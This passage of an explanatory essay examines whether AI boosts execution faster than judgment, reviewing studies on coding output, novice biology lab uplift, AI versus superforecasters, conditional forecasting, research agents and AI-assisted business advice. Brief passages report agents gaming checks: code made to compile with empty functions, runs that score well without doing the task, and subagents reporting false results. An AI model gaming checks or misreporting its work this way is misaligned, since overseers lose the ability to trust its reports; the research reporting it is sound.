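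Neither Demirer and colleagues nor He and colleagues separate poor judgment from other explanations. A developer who writes three times the code but publishes few more releases may be choosing bad projects, but she may also be waiting for a reviewer or still finishing the work. At He's company, managers who let AI do more of the reviewing may have been careless, or they may have sensibly saved human reviewers' time for the changes that needed it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage. He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra code was worth. To isolate judgment, researchers would have to rate people's choices of what to build and what to approve, then test whether the same tool helped the better choosers more.

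These results weaken the amplification argument's first premise wherever people still have to approve or adopt what AI produces, because ten times the work then has much less than ten times the effect. But reviewers also catch mistakes, and the company kept up its pace partly by having them review less. Some harmful plans also need neither a reviewer's approval nor customers.

### Why execution improves first

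A common explanation for why AI's execution has improved ahead of its judgment is that execution is easier to train. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The check has to be practical to run an enormous number of times and reliable enough that passing it means success.

Code and mathematics have such checks. A computer can run a program against its tests, compare an answer with the known one, or verify a formal proof. If a set of tests takes one minute, a single machine can score 1,440 attempts a day. The health minister's trial takes three seasons to score one attempt, and unusual weather could spoil the result. People may never agree on whether getting rid of malaria was worth a greater risk of dengue.

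METR's results offer some support for this. The agents it tested do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole rather than scoring it automatically. But progress is easiest to measure on tasks that can be checked automatically, so researchers may be missing progress elsewhere.

Several cases fit the explanation less well. Autocomplete raised commits by 36 per cent in 2022, using a model trained mainly to predict the next piece of existing code. Demirer and colleagues attribute AI's early arrival in programming to the structure of code and the large supply of examples to learn from. METR's trend also goes back to 2019, before AI developers used much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though the faster growth since 2024 fits the explanation better.

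AI doesn't help equally with all checkable work either. At He's company, it raised output by 44 per cent in code collections begun since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Tests can check old code as well as new, but the older collections may depend more on knowledge that only long-serving staff have, or AI may work better with the more modern technology in the newer ones.

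Writing is harder to explain this way, because AI has helped people with it even though there is no automatic test for a good letter. Developers can instead train models on examples and on people's ratings, which are easy to collect but not very reliable. Automatic checks can be unreliable too, as Sumner found when his agents got the code to compile with empty functions. METR has people examine suspicious runs in case an agent has scored well without doing the task.

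## Factual knowledge and predictive foresight

People can know the current facts without being able to predict what will happen next, and they can know both without being able to act on them. In the malaria story, a ministry that knew all the facts about its rivers still misjudged the dengue mosquito's chances, and even a perfect forecast would not have supplied crews for the sixteen districts that had none. AI might therefore greatly improve a principal's knowledge while doing much less for foresight or execution.

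### Beginners in a laboratory

Amodei's fear about biological weapons assumes that AI can help an untrained person turn information into laboratory results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do this. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together stand in for making a virus.

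The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the procedures. Participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

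Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that, on a typical task, the success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a fifth of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, the central estimate implies that 28 per cent would succeed with it, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that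 far.

The effect was small even though AI models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Bench work may depend on skills that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. The limits of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on hands-on skill. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent managed it, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance.

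Bad information may have mattered as much as missing skill. In a task on analysing genetic sequences, the models frequently gave wrong answers. A specialist might have caught the mistakes, but a beginner has little to check them against. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right ones no more often. Everyone in the trial could search the web, so it didn't compare people who had the facts with people who lacked them.

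The models date from mid-2025 and included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and, for the last two weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project.

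Hong and colleagues also report forecasts from a panel of subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The panel expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The first figure was nearly twice the actual rate and the second about five times. The experts knew far more about the laboratory work than the participants did, but they still did not forecast the results accurately.

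### Jonas on power and prediction

The philosopher Hans Jonas treated the weakness of foresight as a moral problem in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, and his essay *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1980) makes the same argument more briefly. He thinks that for most of history, people's actions had little effect beyond their own surroundings and time. Jonas observes that nobody held a person responsible for the remote effects of an act that was well meant, well considered and well performed. People did not need a "long arm of predictive knowledge" because their power had a short reach.

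Technology has extended human power so far that its effects reach the whole biosphere. These effects also accumulate, so each new act begins from conditions that earlier acts have changed. A river recovers if one village drains a pool, but if every ministry along it sprays every year, the later ones spray a river that earlier spraying has already changed, and together they may destroy what they all depend on. Jonas concludes that ignorance is no longer an excuse for anyone.

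He concludes from this that people have a duty to have knowledge in proportion to the scale of what their actions cause. But he doesn't believe they can fully meet it, because "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". The duty therefore also requires them to recognise their own ignorance and let it restrain their use of power.

Jonas's argument is close to the amplification argument, with foresight in place of wisdom. The malaria plan suggests why the gap might be hard to close. The ministry needs to know only one way to kill mosquitoes, but to foresee the result it needs to know about everything their absence will affect. Still, how far foresight lags behind is partly a question of fact, and Jonas wrote long before language models could forecast anything.

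### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome can't prove a forecast of 40 per cent right or wrong, so forecasters are usually scored over many questions, using the *Brier score*. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines the score for one question as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all the questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25.

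The ministry put the chance of a dengue takeover at 2 per cent, and the good forecaster put it at 40. If the second mosquito takes over, the ministry scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 and the forecaster (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the ministry scores 0.0004 and the forecaster 0.16, so the ministry looks more accurate. One question proves very little, but over many such questions, with the takeover happening 40 per cent of the time, the forecaster averages 0.24 and the ministry 0.38.

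In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The first term, which is 0.24 when *p* = 0.4, remains however good she is.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only 2 per cent of the events in a set happen, anyone who answers 2 per cent for every event will score about 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Because of this problem, it compares each model with the base rate and with other models on the same questions.

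### AI catches up with the superforecasters

A few years ago, language models forecast worse than ordinary people. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an early round of testing, where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the leading models 0.122 to 0.136. Combining models helped. Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the pooled forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 models had overtaken the public on ForecastBench, the main benchmark comparing AI with superforecasters, but GPT-4.5 still trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081.

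In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts a system from Cassi AI at the top, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The figure for Google DeepMind's entry is 14 per cent, so the data don't rule out a real difference there.

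The benchmark has two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from published data series, such as share prices, and AI has an obvious advantage on these because it can look up large amounts of data. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system is the first to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions too. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

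A direct contest earlier in the year had a similar result. Metaculus, a forecasting website, set a team of its best bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that resolved between January and May. On a scale where zero means a draw, the bots finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The bot team had finished 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

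Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest is open to all and had hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI by himself in Texas, and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Luck could have played a large part in a single cup of about fifty questions, and the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

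### Near the limit, or level on the way past

These results cast doubt on a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can predict them, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

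The irreducible error is the term *p*(1 − *p*) in the Brier formula. If trained forecasters already state probabilities close to *p*, AI can improve their scores only by closing the remaining gap. Forecasting 50 per cent when the true probability is 40 per cent adds just 0.01 to the expected score.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the best estimate for the ministry's pools in general is 40 per cent, but last year's trap counts would divide them into two equal groups with takeover chances of 10 and 70 per cent. A forecaster who had read the counts would average 0.15 instead of 0.24. AI can read far more than a person can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. Its author thinks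 a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that people often rely on intuition only because they lack time for analysis.

The results so far are compatible with the prediction, which allows for parity. The September cup also covered topics beyond geopolitics and wasn't a match against a trained team. Even in the contest with the professionals, the bots did better than them on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no ones, although Metaculus cautions that these samples are small. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the prediction is imprecise, because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

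In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander argued in July that Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, perhaps about other skills as well, if AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, but wrong if it keeps improving. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

For the amplification argument, the price of forecasts may matter more than whether AI or human forecasters are more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A minister who would never have commissioned a panel of superforecasters can now ask for a forecast before every order she gives, even if she wants to know which order will do the most harm.

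### People who forecast with AI

Whether an easily obtained forecast improves the principal's own foresight depends on how she uses it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot experiment with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, some with a language model, but each person entered a separate forecast on questions from Polymarket. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The paper gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50 per cent would score 25.

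| Who made the forecast | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The models alone, on average | 4 models | 5.5 |

On average, AI made little difference to the 42 people who had it. Their mean score works out at about 13.6, against 14.7 for people without AI, and the models would have done far better alone. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. Ming suggests that the model reinforced their first opinion when it could have challenged it.

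The nine people who reasoned with the model scored 3.8, slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though Ming describes them as matching or beating the market. They scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from another person's point of view. General cognitive ability strongly predicted accuracy among people without AI, but not across everyone who had AI. The experiment can't show that a better way of using AI would have made the others accurate, because it had only nine people in each of two groups and Ming formed the groups after watching how people behaved. Ming plans a larger, pre-registered replication.

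AI advice may also make a crowd's forecasts less accurate if many people consult the same models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews research in which AI advice improved individuals' accuracy but reduced the crowd's. This is probably because averaging forecasts tends to cancel out mistakes only when people make them independently, rather than taking them from the same adviser.

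An accurate forecast can even lead to a worse result in some respects. The same review describes a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales. The forecasts improved and the bakery wasted less, but it also sold less. The review doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a shop that bakes exactly what it expects to sell will run out on roughly half of all days. If losing a customer costs more than throwing away a loaf, the baker should make more than the forecast amount, which can't be worked out from a sales forecast alone.

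### Forecasting the effects of one's own action

Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen. A principal deciding what to do needs to know what will happen if she takes a particular action, which is harder to predict and much harder to check.

Suppose that half of a country's districts are wet and half are dry, and that local officials spray 80 per cent of the wet districts and 20 per cent of the dry ones. Spraying cuts the chance of a malaria outbreak from 50 to 40 per cent in wet districts and from 10 to 5 per cent in dry ones. But since officials mostly spray where malaria is worst, 33 per cent of sprayed districts have an outbreak and only 18 per cent of unsprayed ones do. A forecaster who answers 33 per cent when asked about a sprayed district is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who concludes from this that spraying causes malaria has made a serious mistake.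 Spraying every district rather than none would cut the average chance of an outbreak from 30 to 22.5 per cent.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write *P*(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of an outcome *Y* when *X* happens to be true, and *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) for its probability when someone intervenes to make *X* true. In the example these are 33 and 22.5 per cent. Tournaments can score forecasts of the first by waiting for cases in which *X* occurs. They can't ordinarily score a forecast of an intervention's effect, because nobody sees how the same district would have fared without the spraying.

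Lee and colleagues get round this with Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations compete. They save a game, copy it, change one thing in the copy and let both versions run. In one check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, and the game is much simpler than the real world, with rule-based opponents.

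In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. Researchers there told him they still thought AI was worse at this than top superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test. One remedy is to ask about each kind of case separately. In the malaria example, a forecaster who compares wet districts only with other wet districts, and dry with dry, finds the true benefit of spraying. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through, but AI could do it. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if a gap in the forecaster's factual knowledge leads them to leave out a factor that matters.

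A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose that the dengue mosquito has a 40 per cent chance of taking over if the minister sprays and none if she doesn't. She will spray only if the announced chance of a takeover is below one-third, the break-even point in the earlier calculation. If her agents announce 40 per cent, she cancels the programme and the true chance becomes zero, but if they announce zero, she sprays and it becomes 40 per cent. Any single number they announce will be wrong, even though they know everything there is to know. To be accurate, they have to say how the chance depends on her choice, as in "40 per cent if you spray".

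Other forecasts have a smaller effect on what they predict. If a warning of a 60 per cent chance of an outbreak leads enough people to hang up bed nets, the chance may fall to 30 per cent, and the forecaster has to find a number that will still be correct once people have heard it. This will come up more often as more people act on AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Mantic saying that customers already use its forecasts when deciding on trades. A large enough trade moves the price being forecast.

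### Distant, new and chaotic events

The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts about four months ahead, while Jonas was concerned with effects that accumulate over generations. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the reporter he thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three may be making the same mistake, and nobody can score their forecasts for fourteen years. Researchers would like to test an AI that knows nothing of recent history by having it forecast that history.

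In the simulated games, the models forecast less accurately at long range, which hints at what might go wrong. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. The models also became badly overconfident about the size of civilisations' treasuries. Treasuries should have fallen below the models' low estimates only 10 per cent of the time, but at the longest horizons about half did, according to an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite. The nine models included GPT-5.1 and o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

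Events without precedent are hard to forecast because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. AI progress is an example. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15 per cent, and a bot won. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI development every year. Some researchers reply that events soundly given a 5 per cent chance should still happen about one time in twenty, and that forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, so a run of misses may amount to a single piece of bad luck. The panel in the laboratory trial, by contrast, expected AI to help beginners far more than it did.

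People who use AI forecasts therefore need practical judgment to decide when to trust them on unfamiliar kinds of question, and a good score on familiar questions does not settle it. Alexander asked AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced through checks on data centres. They gave estimates of 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, but he also noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

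Some events may remain unpredictable however good AI becomes. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow until they make the forecast useless, which for the weather happens after about 15 days. If these errors doubled every two days, meteorologists would have to measure the atmosphere 32 times as precisely to extend a useful forecast from 15 days to 25, and 32 times as precisely again to add another ten days. Chaos doesn't rule out every long forecast. People who live near the minister's rivers know when the rains usually come, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Where the limit does apply, better AI cannot close the gap between power and prediction, and only the second half of Jonas's duty, recognising one's ignorance, remains possible.

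## Practical judgment

A principal with a good forecast still has a lot to decide. Even if she knows the correct odds of a dengue takeover, the health minister has to decide whether killing mosquitoes is a better use of the money than bed nets and medicines, whether the villagers' attachment to fishing should weigh against children's lives, and whether a model built from other rivers fits the ones in her districts. Once the spraying starts, she also has to decide how bad the trap counts must get before she stops.

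Some of these decisions involve further questions of fact. For instance, a forecaster could estimate how many children the nets would save. But somebody has to think to ask, and then decide how much to rely on the answer.

### Problems that calculation doesn't settle

The most detailed recent account of this ability in connection with AI is *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), by a group of psychologists and computer scientists that includes the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It describes wisdom as a set of strategies for handling *intractable* problems, which analytic techniques can't solve, and lists seven things that can make a problem intractable. The table applies this list to the malaria programme.

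| Kind of problem | What makes it intractable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict have no common scale | Children's lives against a fishing people's way of life |
| Transformative | The decision changes what the chooser wants | A villager who leaves for the town may stop wanting to fish |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list every outcome, or any probabilities would be arbitrary | Nobody has thought of the river fish |
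| Chaotic | Small differences at the start grow too large to predict | The weather in a given week next year |
| Non-stationary | The process itself changes over time | Mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticide |
| Out-of-distribution | The case lies far beyond past experience | Nobody has removed this species from a river before |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too much computing | Crews could visit the twenty districts in 2.4 billion billion different orders |

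Better AI would help with some of these problems more than others. With more computing power, it can find a good route for the crews, if not the best one, and better knowledge might reveal the facts about the fish. But neither can determine how many fishing villages are worth one child's life.

People manage such problems partly with what Johnson and colleagues call *object-level strategies*. Many of these are *heuristics*, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information, such as "avoid the worst case". A heuristic can beat a complicated analysis when data are scarce, because the analysis may fit chance patterns that won't recur. Another strategy is to build a story from causes and comparable cases. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a political consultant imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what might have caused it. The minister could likewise imagine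 that a programme has failed and ask why.

Strategies can also conflict. "Act before the rains" and "test before you scale up" are sensible rules, but the minister can't follow both. Johnson and colleagues therefore add a second layer of *metacognitive* strategies, which people use to monitor and steer their own thinking. People use them to seek out the information that the first layer needs, choose between conflicting rules, and watch the results for signs that a rule has stopped working. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who realises that a much more junior colleague knows a patient's history better than she does, and asks him. The minister who sprayed before the rains failed at the second and third of these tasks, but not the first.

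The account doesn't fully explain good judgment. One of its metacognitive strategies is a willingness to defer to other people's expertise "when appropriate", but most of the difficulty is knowing when deferring is appropriate. The cardiologist, for example, would have been unwise to defer to a junior colleague about the surgery itself. The account is more useful for classifying failures, because it distinguishes a principal who never looked for the relevant information from one who had it and chose badly.

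Johnson and colleagues think that AI is especially weak at metacognition. As evidence, they cite models that invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and models that misjudge their own abilities. They also doubt that ordinary training will fix this, since it mostly scores a model's output and may reward a good answer reached for bad reasons. They wrote this in May 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since.

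### Smith's contrast between reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that AI lacked something more basic than strategies. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasts *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers excel at, with *judgment*, which he says includes a commitment to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A system that only reckons can process a map of trap counts perfectly, but someone with judgment knows that the map stands for real pools and real children, cares whether it is accurate, and will give it up if it turns out to be wrong. Smith repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't "give a damn". He thought that existing methods would lead only to better reckoning, though he didn't rule out that a machine could someday have judgment.

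One reply is that the amplification argument is about what happens to people, so how a system acts matters more than whether it cares. If the minister's agents reliably check their map against the pools and report any mismatch, the villagers are as safe as they would be with agents that cared. Caring is also not enough, because the minister who sprayed too soon cared a great deal about saving children.

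A defender of Smith could answer that a system with no stake in the world will check what its training taught it to check and miss anything else that turns out to matter. If so, the lack of commitment should eventually show in AI systems' behavior, particularly on long projects where nobody has told them what to look for.

### Six days on a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such projects. Each was based on the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000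 of model use and a separate computing allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

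The agents first went wrong when they had to decide what to do with those ideas. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

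As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One of these, a subagent of their own, did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later raised, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. When one outside reviewing tool gave more favorable reviews than the others, both agents relied on it too much. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the agents sought information and monitored results, but they were bad at choosing between conflicting signals and at changing course.

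The agents' conduct gives some support to both sides of the argument about Smith. They gave up attractive claims when their own experiments contradicted them, and the lead agents caught all five false results that Kirgis and colleagues found the subagents had reported. That looks like a concern for accuracy, whatever lies behind it, but the agents seemed unable to tell which of their faults mattered.

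Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that nothing had worked, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim. No one gave human researchers the same six days for comparison, and the original authors had spent months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked judgment or creativity, or got stuck on an early idea.

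To check whether the software around the model was at fault, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own system. The results were similar, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### What a test of wise reasoning can show

Six-day projects with expert graders are expensive, so researchers would like a cheaper test. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with tasks psychologists use on people. A participant reads about a social dilemma or a choice between values that are hard to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Human raters score the reflections against fixed criteria. For AI, the scenarios would have to be new, so that a model couldn't repeat an answer from its training data. Some should involve decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether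 to carry out an ethically debatable request.

A high score would show that a model can reason wisely about a dilemma it is given, but not that it notices dilemmas for itself or acts on its own reasoning. The research agents' AI reviewers, for example, wrote sound criticisms that led to no real change of plan.

A good test would also include cases in which delay is the mistake. If every case resembles the malaria programme, a model that always recommends a trial will get full marks. Kirgis and colleagues had this problem with their AI reviewers. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers were recognising bad work or would have rejected anything. Even with a good test, Johnson and colleagues say, nothing can replace seeing how a system behaves in the real world, so they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

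### Smarter with AI, and just as overconfident

One part of practical judgment is knowing how often you are wrong, and researchers have tested this more directly in people who use AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Everyone had ChatGPT on the same screen and had to consult it at least once per problem. On average, they got 12.98 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.45.

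A second study, with 452 people, had its own comparison group without AI. It also offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first study hadn't tried to be accurate.

| Group | Correct answers | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The paper later appeared in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a title that fits these figures well. The headline of HIIT's news item about it, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is more doubtful, because people without AI overestimated their scores just as much. AI raised performance but left this kind of self-knowledge about the same, as the amplification argument's second premise would predict.

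The participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62 per cent of the time with AI and 61 per cent without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. AI therefore made little difference to people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which was weak even without it.

In most studies of this kind, the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues detected the effect among people who worked without AI but not among those who used it. They suggest that AI may have made people about equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they were doing. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more.

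In the first study, 59 per cent of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. The version they used, GPT-4o, averaged 13.65 correct answers on its own, slightly more than participants averaged with its help. If a newer model got 17 right, people who copied its answers and guessed 17 would look well calibrated even if they were no better at noticing mistakes. Law-school problems also have one correct answer each, so the studies provide little evidence about how people decide which problem to work on or when to stop.

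### A business adviser in Kenya

Running a business requires many decisions of that kind. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. They randomly gave about half the owners a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which usually answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide, to control for the effect of being offered any help at all. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

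Otis and colleagues found no clear effect on average revenue and profit over the next two months. But in the final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been performing below the median beforehand did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the AI, while those above it may have gained more than 15 per cent. The gain is less certain than the loss. In the working paper, chance alone would produce an effect as large as the stronger group's about 7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the weaker group's.

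Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart by their messages, it was right only 49 per cent of the time. The owners differed in which suggestions they used. When weaker performers described changes to their businesses, 39 per cent of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with AI. Such changes lose money if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger performers with AI described changes that suited their business, such as a new source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

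Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later article for managers, that the weaker performers lacked the judgment to filter the advice. That is plausible, but they inferred this from an exploratory analysis of what the owners said they had changed, rather than measuring judgment. An owner with little money may cut prices because she can't afford to try anything else. Columbia Business School, reporting co-author David Holtz's views, mentions both telling good advice from bad and knowing how to put advice into action, and the second depends partly on execution power.

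The result also differs from earlier experiments, in which AI helped the least productive workers most. The workers in those experiments did narrow tasks such as writing advertisements or answering customers' messages, where the AI's suggestions tended to be either mostly useful or mostly harmful. The Kenyan owners each received about two dozen suggestions, on everything from crop pests to staff, and had to choose among them.

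### Recognising good advice

In *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, an article about this experiment, the HBS AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from AI and picks the wrong one is better off than she would be without AI. The answer depends on both the adviser and the person choosing. Suppose a business owner gets 24 suggestions, half of them good. Each good suggestion she adopts gains her 1 unit, and each bad one loses her 1. A discerning owner adopts three in ten of the good suggestions and one in ten of the bad ones, so she gains 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4 units. An undiscerning owner, with those rates reversed, loses 2.4 units.

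In general, if a share *g* of the suggestions are good, and the owner adopts good ones with probability *h* and bad ones with probability *f*, each suggestion is worth

*gh* − (1 − *g*)*f*.

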